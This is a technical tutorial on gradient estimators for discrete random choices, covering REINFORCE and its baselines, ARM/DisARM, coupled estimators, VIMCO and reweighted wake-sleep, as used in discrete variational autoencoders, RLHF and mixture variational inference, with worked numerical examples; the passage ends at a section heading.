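# Gradient estimators for discrete choices: from mixture weights in variational inference to reward and policy models

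## Why is it hard to differentiate through a random choice?

A discrete choice is a random pick of one option out of K. Many machine-learning models contain such a step: a mixture model picks the component that will generate a data point, a language model picks its next token (a word or a piece of one), and a software agent picks a tool to call. Usually a neural network outputs K numbers, the logits ℓ(1) to ℓ(K), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

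p(k) = exp(ℓ(k)) / [exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K))]

After the pick, a function f, the objective function, assigns option k a number, its outcome. Training looks for the logits that make the average outcome as large as possible:

J = p(1) f(1) + p(2) f(2) + … + p(K) f(K)

Gradient ascent increases J in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which lists how fast J changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. When the model includes a discrete choice, the gradient is hard to compute, so most practical methods use a gradient estimator, which approximates it from random samples.

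The same problem also arises outside machine learning. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes it in variational inference, reinforcement learning, financial option pricing, queueing theory and experimental design. The survey covers continuous random variables, where J is an integral. For a discrete choice, the integral becomes the sum above.

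We only need to find the gradient with respect to the logits. As *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to a network's parameters as the logit gradient multiplied by the derivative of the logits with respect to those parameters. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network layer by layer, easily computes that derivative.

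### Two models with the same objective

A variational autoencoder compresses a data point x, such as an image, into a code and reconstructs x from it. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model with continuous codes. In the discrete version, the code k is one of K options. The encoder network takes x and outputs a probability q(k|x) for each code. The decoder network takes a code k and outputs a probability p(x|k) for the data point. A prior p(k) gives the probability of each code before any data are observed.

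Ideally training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model, but that requires a sum over every possible code. Training therefore maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = average over k drawn from q(k|x) of [log p(x, k) − log q(k|x)]

Here p(x, k) is the joint probability p(k) p(x|k). The name comes from an identity that *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives in a few lines:

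log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(k|x) ‖ p(k|x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of the log-ratio log(q/p). It is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. So the ELBO can never exceed log p(x), and the gap closes as the encoder's distribution approaches p(k|x), the true distribution of codes for that data point. Kingma and Welling also write the bound in a second form, which is easier to interpret:

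ELBO = average of log p(x|k) − KL(q(k|x) ‖ p(k))

The average measures how well the decoder reconstructs x, and the KL term pulls the encoder towards the prior.

The decoder's parameters are easy to train because they affect log p(x, k) but not which code is sampled. One can sample a code, differentiate log p(x, k) and get a gradient that is correct on average. The encoder's parameters determine how often each code is sampled, so differentiating inside the average generally gives the wrong gradient for them.

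The other setting is a language model trained on reward. A policy is a model that samples actions, which here are tokens. Given a prompt x, the policy π samples a response y one token at a time, each from a softmax over the vocabulary. A rollout is one complete sampled run, from prompt to outcome. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the response can be treated as a single choice from a very large set.

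The outcome often comes from a reward model, a learned model r(x, y) that scores the response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train one. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the reward model until the sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) of the difference between its two scores matches the probability that people prefer one response to the other. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, an automatic verifier can supply the outcome instead.

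A reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and a policy that maximises the learned score alone may end up exploiting its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model ρ, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β KL(π(y|x) ‖ ρ(y|x))

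The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early use of this penalty, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it token by token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In practice, training code estimates the KL term with the log-ratio log(π/ρ) of each sampled response, which equals the KL divergence on average. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), this log-ratio can be very large on rare samples, which makes the estimate noisy.

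Both objectives are an average score minus a KL divergence from a fixed or slowly changing distribution. *Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search* (Drolet, Al-Hafez and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence directly, treating the encoder as the policy and the decoder's log-likelihood as the return (total reward). Like a language model generating text, the encoder generates its code one block at a time, with each block conditional on those before it. During training, however, the decoder learns alongside the encoder, so the autoencoder's f keeps changing, whereas the reward model normally stays frozen while the policy learns.

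### The exact gradient in a small case

Take three options with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and outcomes (1, 2, 4). The average outcome is

J = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.5

To get the gradient, start with the effect of one logit on the probabilities. The log of the softmax is log p(k) = ℓ(k) − log[exp(ℓ(1)) + … + exp(ℓ(K))]. Its derivative with respect to ℓ(j) is 1 − p(j) if k = j, and −p(j) otherwise. Multiplying by p(k) turns the derivative of the log-probability into the derivative of the probability:

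∂p(k)/∂ℓ(j) = p(k) × (1 − p(j)) if k = j, and −p(k) × p(j) otherwise

For the third logit this gives rates of change of (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09). Raising that logit makes option 3 more likely and takes probability from the other two in proportion to what they had. Weighting each change by its outcome gives the slope of the average:

−0.07 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 + 0.09 × 4 = 0.25

The same steps work for any logit. Only the term k = j contributes p(j) f(j), while every term contributes −p(j) p(k) f(k), and these last terms add up to −p(j) J. So

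∂J/∂ℓ(j) = p(j) × (f(j) − J)

that is, probability times (outcome minus average).

| Option | Probability | Outcome | Outcome minus average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The entries sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Option 1 has a positive outcome, but its entry is negative because that outcome is below average. Adding the whole gradient to the logits once changes the probabilities to roughly (0.59, 0.26, 0.15) and raises the average outcome from 1.5 to about 1.72.

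In reinforcement learning, the outcome minus the average is the advantage of an action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gradient has the same product of probability and advantage for policies that act over many steps, with an extra factor for how often the policy visits each state. Because of the probability factor, a good option that the model almost never picks gets almost no gradient. If option 3 had probability 0.001, its gradient entry could not exceed 0.003, however clearly its outcome beat the others. Shared parameters can make this worse. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that are useless in the states an agent has visited but necessary in one it has not yet reached. It proves that, when the states share features, updates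 at the visited states can reduce such an action's probability exponentially before the agent reaches the state where it is needed.

In the ELBO and the KL-penalised reward, f contains the log-probability of the sampled option, so f itself depends on the logits. The same gradient formula still holds, with the log-ratio included in f. The extra term in the gradient is the average of the derivative of log p(k), which equals the sum of the derivatives of the probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

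### Why backpropagation fails at the sampling step

A computer typically draws from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) by generating a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. It returns option 1 if u is below 0.7, option 2 if u is between 0.7 and 0.9, and option 3 otherwise. If u = 0.85, the sample is option 2, with outcome 2. Raising the third logit by 0.1 moves the boundaries to about 0.693 and 0.891, so u still falls between them and the outcome is still 2. The slope of the outcome is zero for this u and for almost every other value of u.

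The average, however, rose from 1.5 to about 1.526. All of that gain comes from the few values of u that a boundary passed over. About 0.7% of draws switch from option 1 to option 2 and gain 1 each, and about 0.9% switch from option 2 to option 3 and gain 2 each, for a total of about 0.026. Backpropagation misses these jumps because it computes the slope at the sampled point, where the chosen option stays the same.

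The argmax, which returns the highest-scoring option, is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at ties (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that backpropagation therefore cannot learn through it. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2024) calls the derivative of a random draw undefined, since the draw is not a function of the logits until we make the random number an explicit input, as above. Once we do, the derivative is zero wherever it exists.

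The exact formula sums over all the options instead of sampling one, which is the right approach for three options and an f that is quick to compute. The softmax gives all K probabilities at once, but f has to be evaluated for every option, including those the model would hardly ever pick. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, consider K evaluations impractical when f is a neural network. The number of evaluations grows exponentially when a model makes several choices, in sequence or in parallel, because n choices among K options have K^n combinations. One of the autoencoders that Shah and colleagues train makes four choices, each among eight options. That is a small model by current standards, but an exact gradient would already take 8^4 = 4,096 decoder evaluations for each image at each training step. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions,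 which is far too many to sum over, so policy training has to work from a handful of rollouts.

### Bias, variance and the two families of estimators

A gradient estimate built from samples is itself random, so judging it means asking how it behaves over many repetitions. Write g for the exact gradient and ĝ for the estimate. The bias is the difference between the average of ĝ and g. The variance is the average squared distance between ĝ and its own average, added up over all logits. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between ĝ and g, and it splits exactly into two parts:

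mean squared error = (length of the bias)² + variance

Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N but does not change the bias. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators for this reason and because unbiased gradients allow convergence guarantees for stochastic optimisation. Lower variance allows larger steps, so optimisation needs fewer of them. Comparisons should also account for computation, because an estimator that needs ten evaluations of f competes with one that needs only one evaluation and is averaged over ten samples.

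Mean squared error can be misleading on its own. In the three-option example, plain backpropagation through the sampling step always returns (0, 0, 0), so its variance is zero, its bias is −g, and its mean squared error is 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.195. An unbiased estimator with variance v has a larger error than this until it averages more than v/0.195 samples. But the unbiased estimator will improve the model if the steps are small enough, while the constant zero never will.

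Most practical estimators belong to one of two families, which differ in what they differentiate. The score-function family, also known as REINFORCE, differentiates the probabilities. It samples an option and multiplies the value of f for that option by the gradient of the option's log-probability. Because it needs only the value of f, f can be a verifier or any other black box. The estimator is unbiased for discrete choices, but it has high variance, which Kingma and Welling judged too high for their purposes.

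Pathwise, or reparameterized, estimators differentiate f. They write the sample as a smooth function of the parameters and independent noise. For example, a Gaussian sample with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. A small change in μ then shifts the sample slightly, and the slope of f gives the effect on the outcome. These estimators are the usual default for continuous variables. They are unbiased and typically have low variance, though Mohamed and colleagues found that other estimators can have lower variance when f has sharp peaks.

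A discrete choice has no such smooth path. In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) prove that for common discrete variables no pathwise estimator is unbiased for every differentiable f. Informally, this is because the average J depends only on the values of f at the options, while a pathwise estimator uses the slopes of f. Bending f between the options can change its slopes there without changing its values, so the estimator's answer changes while the true gradient stays the same. Pathwise methods for discrete choices therefore have some bias. Some replace the pick with a smooth blend of options, as in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016). Straight-through methods keep the real pick but substitute a smooth derivative for it.

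## How does the score-function estimator work, and why is it noisy?

The score-function estimator avoids the bias of the pathwise methods because it differentiates the probabilities instead of f.

### From an identity to an estimator

The derivation rests on one rule of calculus: the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function. For a probability, this rearranges to

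∂p(k)/∂ℓ(j) = p(k) × ∂log p(k)/∂ℓ(j)

Statisticians call the derivative of the log-probability the score, which gives the estimator its name. Fix one logit ℓ(j) and write s(k) for the score of option k with respect to it. For the softmax, s(k) is 1 − p(j) if k = j and −p(j) otherwise. Substituting the identity into the derivative of the average outcome gives

∂J/∂ℓ(j) = f(1) ∂p(1)/∂ℓ(j) + … + f(K) ∂p(K)/∂ℓ(j)
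= p(1) × f(1) s(1) + … + p(K) × f(K) s(K)

The last line is an average of f(k) s(k) over options drawn with probabilities p. We can therefore estimate it by drawing one option k this way, evaluating f(k), and returning f(k) s(k).

This derivation also proves that the estimator is unbiased, because its last line is the estimator's average and equals the exact gradient. No step differentiates f, so f can be a black box. The proof requires that a small change in the parameters leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged. Mohamed and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which x is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ and f(x) = x. The average of f is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2, but the score-function estimator returns −1/2 on average. Raising θ adds outcomes at the upper edge that no sample drawn under the old θ contains. A softmax avoids the problem because every option always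 has a positive probability.

Several groups independently derived the score-function estimator in the 1960s, one of them to design nuclear reactors. Ronald Williams introduced it to reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

### Where the noise comes from

In the running example, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and outcomes (1, 2, 4), the exact gradient for the third logit is 0.25. The score is 0.9 if the sample is option 3 and −0.1 otherwise. The table lists every possible one-sample estimate, first using f and then using f minus the average outcome, 1.5. An option's contribution to the variance is its probability times the squared distance between its estimate and 0.25.

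| Sampled option | Probability | Estimate, no baseline | Contribution to variance | Estimate, baseline 1.5 | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.086 | +0.05 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.041 | −0.05 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +3.60 | 1.122 | +2.25 | 0.400 |
| All | 1 | 0.25 on average | 1.249 | 0.25 on average | 0.446 |

Both versions are correct on average, but without a baseline no single estimate is close to the true gradient. Nine draws in ten push the third logit slightly down, and the tenth pushes it up by more than fourteen times the true gradient. That rare draw accounts for about 90% of the variance with or without the baseline. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient requires averaging about 2,000 samples without the baseline and about 710 with it.

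The pattern holds for rare options in general. Suppose an option has a small probability ε and its value of f exceeds the average by Δ. The true gradient for its logit is εΔ. With the average as baseline, the estimate is close to Δ in a fraction ε of draws and close to zero in the rest, so its variance is about εΔ². The standard deviation is then about 1/√ε times the gradient, and reducing it to the size of the gradient takes roughly 1/ε samples, or about a thousand evaluations of f for an option with probability 0.001.

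The size of f also adds noise. Adding 100 to all three outcomes leaves the best option and the exact gradient of 0.25 unchanged, but raises the one-sample variance without a baseline from 1.25 to about 968. Mohamed and colleagues make the same point with a function that always returns 100. Its true gradient is zero, but the estimates still vary because each one is 100 times a random score. They also show that if f is a sum of D terms, the variance can grow with the square of D, even when most of the terms are unrelated to the parameter in question.

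### Why a baseline adds no bias

Subtracting a baseline b from f(k) changes the estimate from f(k) × s(k) to (f(k) − b) × s(k). This changes the average by −b times the average score. The average score is the sum of the derivatives of the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

So b can be any number, or any function of the input, as long as it does not depend on the sampled option. Otherwise b does not factor out of the average. In the extreme case b = f(k), the estimate is always zero.

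The average outcome is the usual choice, but it is not always the best one. The variance is a quadratic function of b, with its minimum at

b* = average of f(k) s(k)² / average of s(k)²

The baseline b* is an average of the outcomes in which options with large scores count for more. For the third logit it is 0.335/0.09 ≈ 3.72, close to the outcome of the rare option. The three possible estimates become 0.27, 0.17 and 0.25, and the variance falls from 0.446 to below 0.002. This baseline suits only the third logit. Summed over all three logits, the variance is 2.96 without a baseline, 1.22 with 3.72, and 0.72 with the average outcome. The best single baseline for all three is about 2.37, which gives 0.38. In reinforcement learning, the value function (the expected return from the current state) is not the optimal baseline in general, but *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal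 Baselines* (2022) derives conditions under which it is. b* is hard to use because estimating it requires good information about the outcomes of rare options, and a shortage of that information is what caused the noise. The plain average is much easier to estimate.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Usually nobody knows the average outcome either, and training a second network to predict it adds cost and another source of error. If the model draws n independent samples k(1) to k(n) for the same input, each sample can use the mean of the others as its baseline:

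estimate = (1/n) × sum over i of [f(k(i)) − mean of the other n − 1 outcomes] × s(k(i))

The other samples are independent of k(i), so the argument above applies and the estimator stays unbiased. No extra evaluations of f are necessary beyond the n that averaging would use anyway. A little algebra turns the formula into

estimate = 1/(n − 1) × sum over i of [f(k(i)) − f̄] × s(k(i))

where f̄ is the mean of all n outcomes. This is the textbook estimate of a covariance. Mohamed and colleagues point out that, because the average score is zero, the exact gradient is the covariance between the outcome and the score. The leave-one-out estimator computes that covariance from a sample. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would shrink the estimate by a factor (n − 1)/n on average.

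With two samples a and b the formula reduces to

½ × [f(a) − f(b)] × [s(a) − s(b)]

In the running example, the leave-one-out estimate for the third logit from two samples is 1.5 if they are options 3 and 1, 1 if they are options 3 and 2, and zero in the other 82% of cases. Its variance is 0.29, compared with 0.62 without a baseline and 0.22 with the exact average as the baseline. With four samples, the variances are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively, so the leave-one-out mean is almost as good a baseline as the exact average.

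*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) usually gets the credit for this estimator, though the idea of comparing samples with one another comes from earlier work on variational inference. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) measured how much it helps on a trained autoencoder whose code has 20 variables with ten options each. With four samples, the logarithm of the gradient variance was 13.81 for plain REINFORCE and 7.06 with the leave-one-out baseline. If the logarithm is natural, the baseline reduced the variance by a factor of about 850. Some more elaborate estimators did worse than either, with values of 15.55 and 15.86.

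The same paper also addresses duplicate samples. Two independent draws from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) pick the same option 54% of the time, and such a pair provides no information about the gradient. Kool and colleagues instead draw distinct options and reweight the results to correct for the changed sampling probabilities. In the running example, this cuts the two-sample variance from 0.29 to 0.11 with the same two evaluations of f. The gain depends on duplicates being common. The log-variance fell from 6.65 to 6.29 on a small version of the autoencoder with 100 possible codes, but only from 7.06 to 7.05 on the version with 10^20.

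### Antithetic pairs and averaging out randomness

When a model makes many choices at once, one can reduce the noise by summing exactly over one variable at a time while sampling the rest. The two evaluations of f being compared then differ only in that variable, so whatever the other variables contribute to f cancels in the difference. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization over Discrete Distributions* (Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready, 2018) reports that computing the gradient takes M + 1 evaluations of f for M yes-or-no variables, and M × K for M variables with K options each. For 32 variables with 64 options, that is 2,048 evaluations per input, which is too many for a large decoder.

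ARM, short for Augment-REINFORCE-Merge, gets by with two evaluations of f however many variables there are. Yin and Zhou (2018), in *ARM*, designed it for yes-or-no variables. Take one variable that equals 1 with probability p. Draw a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, and build two samples from it. The sample z equals 1 if u < p, and its partner z′ equals 1 if 1 − u < p. Each has the right distribution, but they tend to disagree, because a low u makes z equal to 1 and z′ equal to 0. Statisticians call such samples antithetic. The gradient estimate is

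[f(z′) − f(z)] × (u − ½)

The ARM estimate is right on average. The exact gradient with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) × [f(1) − f(0)]. The area under the line 1 − 2u is p(1 − p) between 0 and p, and −p(1 − p) between p and 1, so the exact gradient equals the average of f(z) × (1 − 2u). Since 1 − u has the same distribution as u, f(z′) × (2u − 1) has the same average, and the mean of the two expressions is the ARM estimate. With many variables, the method draws a separate u for each and evaluates f once at the full vector z and once at z′.

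For a single variable and an f that never changes sign, Yin and Zhou proved that ARM's worst-case variance is at most 16/25 of REINFORCE's. However, they compared ARM with REINFORCE without a baseline, which is easy to improve on. Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2020) found in *DisARM* that the leave-one-out estimator with two samples, which takes the same amount of computation, did about as well as ARM or better.

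Their explanation is that ARM brings in randomness the problem does not contain. The objective depends only on whether z is 0 or 1, but the estimate also depends on the exact value of u. With p = 0.1, u = 0.02 and u = 0.08 produce the same pair of samples and different gradient estimates. DisARM removes the difference by replacing the ARM estimate with its average over all values of u that lead to the same pair. The result is

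½ × [f(z) − f(z′)] × (±max(p, 1 − p)) for each variable on which the pair disagrees

with a plus sign if z is 1 and a minus sign if z is 0. For variables on which the pair agrees, the estimate is zero. Averaging out part of the randomness in this way is known as Rao-Blackwellization. The variance of any estimator splits into the variance of its conditional average and the average variance left over around it. Rao-Blackwellization drops the leftover part, so it can never increase the variance. It requires no extra evaluations of f, only an average that someone can work out by hand.

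For a yes-or-no variable with f(1) = 4, f(0) = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact gradient is 0.75. The two-sample leave-one-out estimate has a variance of 0.56, and ARM has a variance of 0.19. DisARM has zero variance because its two antithetic samples always differ, which makes the estimate 0.75 every time. At p = 0.1 the advantage is much smaller, with variances of 0.33, 0.293 and 0.292 respectively, because antithetic samples differ only 20% of the time, compared with 18% for independent samples.

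With many variables, ARM has a source of noise that is absent with one. Andriyash and colleagues explain that ARM compares two vectors that differ in many places at once, so the contributions of the other variables no longer cancel. DisARM has the same problem, but it returns zero for every variable on which the two vectors agree, whereas ARM returns a nonzero estimate for every variable unless the two outcomes are equal.

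### From two options to many: a comparison from 2021

A sample from a variable with 64 options has no obvious opposite. The first categorical versions of ARM swapped options, and the number of evaluations could grow with the number of options or its square. Dong, Mnih and Tucker's *Coupled Gradient Estimators for Discrete Latent Variables* reduced this to two evaluations for any number of options. It starts from the two-sample leave-one-out formula and draws the two samples as a coupled pair. Each sample keeps its correct distribution, but the two samples match less often than independent samples would. An importance weight, the probability of the pair under independent sampling divided by its probability under the coupling, removes the bias. Each variable's weight involves only that variable, so the weights are not multiplied together across the whole code.

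The coupling treats a choice among K options as a chain of yes-or-no decisions (is it the first option? if not, is it the second?) and draws each decision antithetically. The weights are valid only if every pair of different options can appear. Asking about the least likely option first guarantees this. In the running example, the coupled pair contains option 3 in 20% of draws instead of 18%, and the variance for the third logit falls from 0.29 to 0.26.

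The idea was tested in 2021 on autoencoders whose code had 32 variables with 64 options each. Every estimator was run five times, for 500,000 steps, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot). The leave-one-out and coupled estimators all used two evaluations of f per gradient. Two of the coupled versions skip the importance weights and apply DisARM directly to the yes-or-no decisions, arranged as a chain or as a tree. The comparison also included RELAX, which lowers the variance with slopes from a smooth version of the choice. The table gives the final training ELBO, where higher is better, with its standard error.

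| Estimator | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −104.03 ± 0.23 | −240.89 ± 0.49 | −122.70 ± 0.80 |
| Coupled, importance-weighted | −103.41 ± 0.23 | −240.08 ± 0.17 | −122.25 ± 0.35 |
| Coupled, chain | −103.35 ± 0.17 | −239.66 ± 0.20 | −121.99 ± 0.17 |
| Coupled, tree | −103.10 ± 0.25 | −239.83 ± 0.29 | −123.08 ± 0.43 |
| RELAX | −102.22 ± 0.34 | −238.81 ± 0.34 | −120.40 ± 0.16 |

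The coupled estimators beat the leave-one-out baseline in most comparisons, usually by about one unit or less, though the tree version fell slightly behind it on Omniglot. Several of these gaps are not much larger than the standard errors. With a linear decoder, all the estimators performed about the same. RELAX did best on all three datasets, which suggests that using slopes of f helps more than clever sampling when f has a usable smooth version. These models were tiny by current standards. The finding that the simple leave-one-out estimator is hard to beat by much has lasted better than any particular coupling.

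### Several samples inside the logarithm

So far f has been a fixed score for each option. Some variational methods use an objective that combines several samples before taking the logarithm. The model draws n codes from the encoder and gives each a weight w(i) = p(x, k(i))/q(k(i)|x). The multi-sample bound is

average of log [(w(1) + … + w(n))/n]

With one sample this is the ELBO, and as n grows it rises towards log p(x), so it gives a tighter target for training.

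Its gradient for the encoder has two parts. The first arises because the weights contain q. It multiplies the score of each code by that code's normalised weight, which is its share of the total, and subtracts the results. Kviman, Molén and Lagergren (2023), in *Improved Variational Bayesian Phylogenetic Inference Using Mixtures*, call this part well-behaved, since the shares are never negative and sum to one. The second part is very noisy because it multiplies the score of every code by the same number, the logarithm of the mean weight, so a code that explains the data well gets no more credit than a useless code drawn alongside it.

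VIMCO, from *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016), gives each code its own signal. In the version that Dong and colleagues use, the signal for code i is

log (mean of all n weights) − log (mean of the other n − 1 weights)

The subtracted baseline depends only on the other codes, so the estimator remains unbiased. Suppose four codes have weights 1, 1, 1 and 13. The shared signal would be log 4 ≈ 1.39 for each. With VIMCO, the code with weight 13 gets 1.39 and the others get log(4/5) ≈ −0.22 each. VIMCO computes these signals from weights it already has, so it needs no extra evaluations. In the 2016 experiments, it consistently outperformed an earlier unbiased estimator that relied on learned baselines, and it was competitive with the biased methods then in use. Dong and colleagues later improved on it by applying DisARM to one code at a time.

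### Reweighted wake-sleep

An older approach does not use an unbiased gradient of the bound. In *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, Bornschein and Bengio (2014) also draw several codes from the encoder and compute their weights, but they use the normalised weights directly to scale each code's contribution to the updates. The decoder update raises the joint probability of each code and the data point, and the encoder update raises the probability of the same codes. In the example with weights 1, 1, 1 and 13, the good code gets 81% of the weight in each update and the others get about 6% each.

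For the encoder, reweighted wake-sleep reverses the sign of the easy part of the ELBO's gradient because it minimises a different divergence. Maximising the ELBO moves the encoder's distribution q towards the true distribution of codes p by minimising KL(q ‖ p). Reweighted wake-sleep instead minimises KL(p ‖ q), which penalises the encoder for missing any code that the data make likely. Drawing from p is impossible, so the method approximates it with reweighted draws from q.

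The approximation introduces bias. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) traces it to the normalisation, which divides by an estimate of p(x) made from the same few samples. With a single sample, the normalised weight is always 1, so the encoder's average update is the average score, which is zero, and the encoder learns nothing. More samples reduce the bias. The 2021 comparison of coupled estimators left out reweighted wake-sleep because of this bias and the different objective.

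*Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) nonetheless uses it to fine-tune StarCoder2-3B, a language model for code, to write optional syntax tags between the ordinary tokens of a program. A tag might mark the start of a statement. Each tag is kept at random, with a probability set by a small added output layer. Training treats the tags as a discrete code and the program text as the data. The method draws four versions of each program, with different tags kept, and weights them as above. To save memory, it then updates the language model on only one version, picked at random in proportion to the normalised weights.

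There were two reasons for the choice of estimator. First, a tag cannot sensibly be half-dropped, so there is no smooth blend to differentiate through. Dropping a tag shortens the sequence and shifts every later token one place to the left, which changes everything the model computes from the sequence length and token positions. Second, Bouayad argues that VIMCO, ARM and DisARM scale their updates with the size of the objective and can become unstable, while the normalised weights in reweighted wake-sleep always sum to one.

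That argument is partly right. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the VIMCO signals unchanged, since they are logarithms of ratios, and a constant added to f cancels in ARM and DisARM too. But differences between samples can still make the signals large. If one of four versions has a log-weight 20 higher than the other three, its VIMCO signal is about 18.6, while its normalised weight is just under 1. Long programs can plausibly produce gaps of that size. Normalised weights cannot exceed 1, but when one is that close to 1, the update depends almost entirely on a single version and the bias is at its worst. Bouayad also cites earlier work showing that VIMCO's signal-to-noise ratio falls as the number of samples grows, but this matters less with only four.

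The experiments do not show which estimator is better. On ten programming languages, the method reduced the average prediction loss per text token by 11.6%, from 0.740 to 0.654, compared with fine-tuning on plain text. On Python, a model trained to write every syntax tag did worse than the plain-text model. Both comparisons test whether optional tags help, and neither replaces reweighted wake-sleep with VIMCO or DisARM.

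## How are gradients for mixture weights estimated in variational inference?

When the approximating distribution in variational inference is a mixture, a discrete choice selects a component, the component generates a continuous point z, and the objective function depends on the choice only through z. Unlike with a plain choice among K options, this continuous step makes unbiased pathwise estimators possible.

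### The ELBO of a mixture

Variational inference approximates the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of an unobserved quantity z given the data x, with a tractable distribution q(z). Many posteriors have more than one peak, unlike a normal distribution. *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference with Mixtures* (Morningstar, Vikram and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which z has two coordinates and the data are their absolute values plus a little noise. Each observation then fits four values of z equally well, one for each combination of signs.

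A mixture can cover several peaks:

q(z) = α(1) q₁(z) + … + α(K) q_K(z)

The q_k are the component distributions, usually normals, and the mixture weights α(k) are a softmax over K logits. With enough normal components, a mixture can approximate any continuous distribution. Write f(z) = log p(x, z) − log q(z), and let f̄(k) be the average of f over points drawn from component k. The ELBO is then

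ELBO = α(1) f̄(1) + … + α(K) f̄(K)

The logarithm contains the density of the whole mixture, so there is no benefit to placing a component where another already has most of the mass. Earlier work trained the components separately and combined them only for evaluation. *Efficient Mixture Learning in Black-Box Variational Inference* (Hotti, Kviman et al., 2024) reports that the components then tended to drift to the same peak.

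The gradient for the weights has the same form as for a plain choice, probability times (outcome minus average):

∂ELBO/∂ℓ(j) = α(j) × (f̄(j) − ELBO)

As with a plain discrete choice, the weights also appear inside f, but that dependence contributes zero to the gradient on average. Unlike with a plain choice, the outcome f̄(j) is itself an average over infinitely many points, so estimating the gradient requires sampling even when there are only three components.

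A one-dimensional example will serve for all the estimators. Let q have two normal components with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, with equal weights. Suppose the posterior consists of the same two normals with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and set log p(x) to zero. Then f(z) is close to log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 around the left peak and close to log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 around the right one. Moving weight from right to left raises the ELBO at a rate of f̄(left) − f̄(right) ≈ 2.19 per unit of weight moved. (The gradient for the left logit is a quarter of that.)

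### Why ordinary sampling gives the weights no gradient

The usual way to sample from a mixture is to pick a component k with probability α(k), draw noise ε, and return z = μ(k) + σ(k)ε. Backpropagating through z gives a pathwise gradient for the mean and standard deviation of the chosen component, but not for the weights, because a small change in them almost never changes k. *Variational Boosting* (2016), which improves an approximation by adding one mixture component at a time, starts from the same problem.

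An automatic differentiation package will still return a gradient estimate for the weights, because they appear in log q(z). This estimate is noise that averages zero whatever the true gradient is, so a program that samples in this way runs without an error but never learns the weights.

### The score function for the weights alone

One remedy is to keep the pathwise estimator for the components and use the score-function estimator for the choice between them. One draw of k and z gives

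estimate for logit j = (f(z) − b) × (1 − α(j) if k = j, and −α(j) otherwise)

where b is a baseline. The cost is one evaluation of log p and K component densities, which log q(z) requires anyway.

In the two-normal example, the estimate of the gradient, 2.19, is 2f(z) if the point came from the left component and −2f(z) if it came from the right. Without a baseline, the estimate is usually about 1.2 or 3.2, and its variance is 1.06. Subtracting the average of f from f(z) as a baseline makes the estimate about 2.2 in both cases and reduces the variance to 0.023.

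The small variance depends on a good baseline. In a real problem, f includes the constant log p(x), and if that is −100, the variance without a baseline is about 40,000. The leave-one-out baseline removes the constant, but with two points the estimator still has a variance of 4.8, because half the time both points come from the same component and the estimate is zero.

### One point from every component

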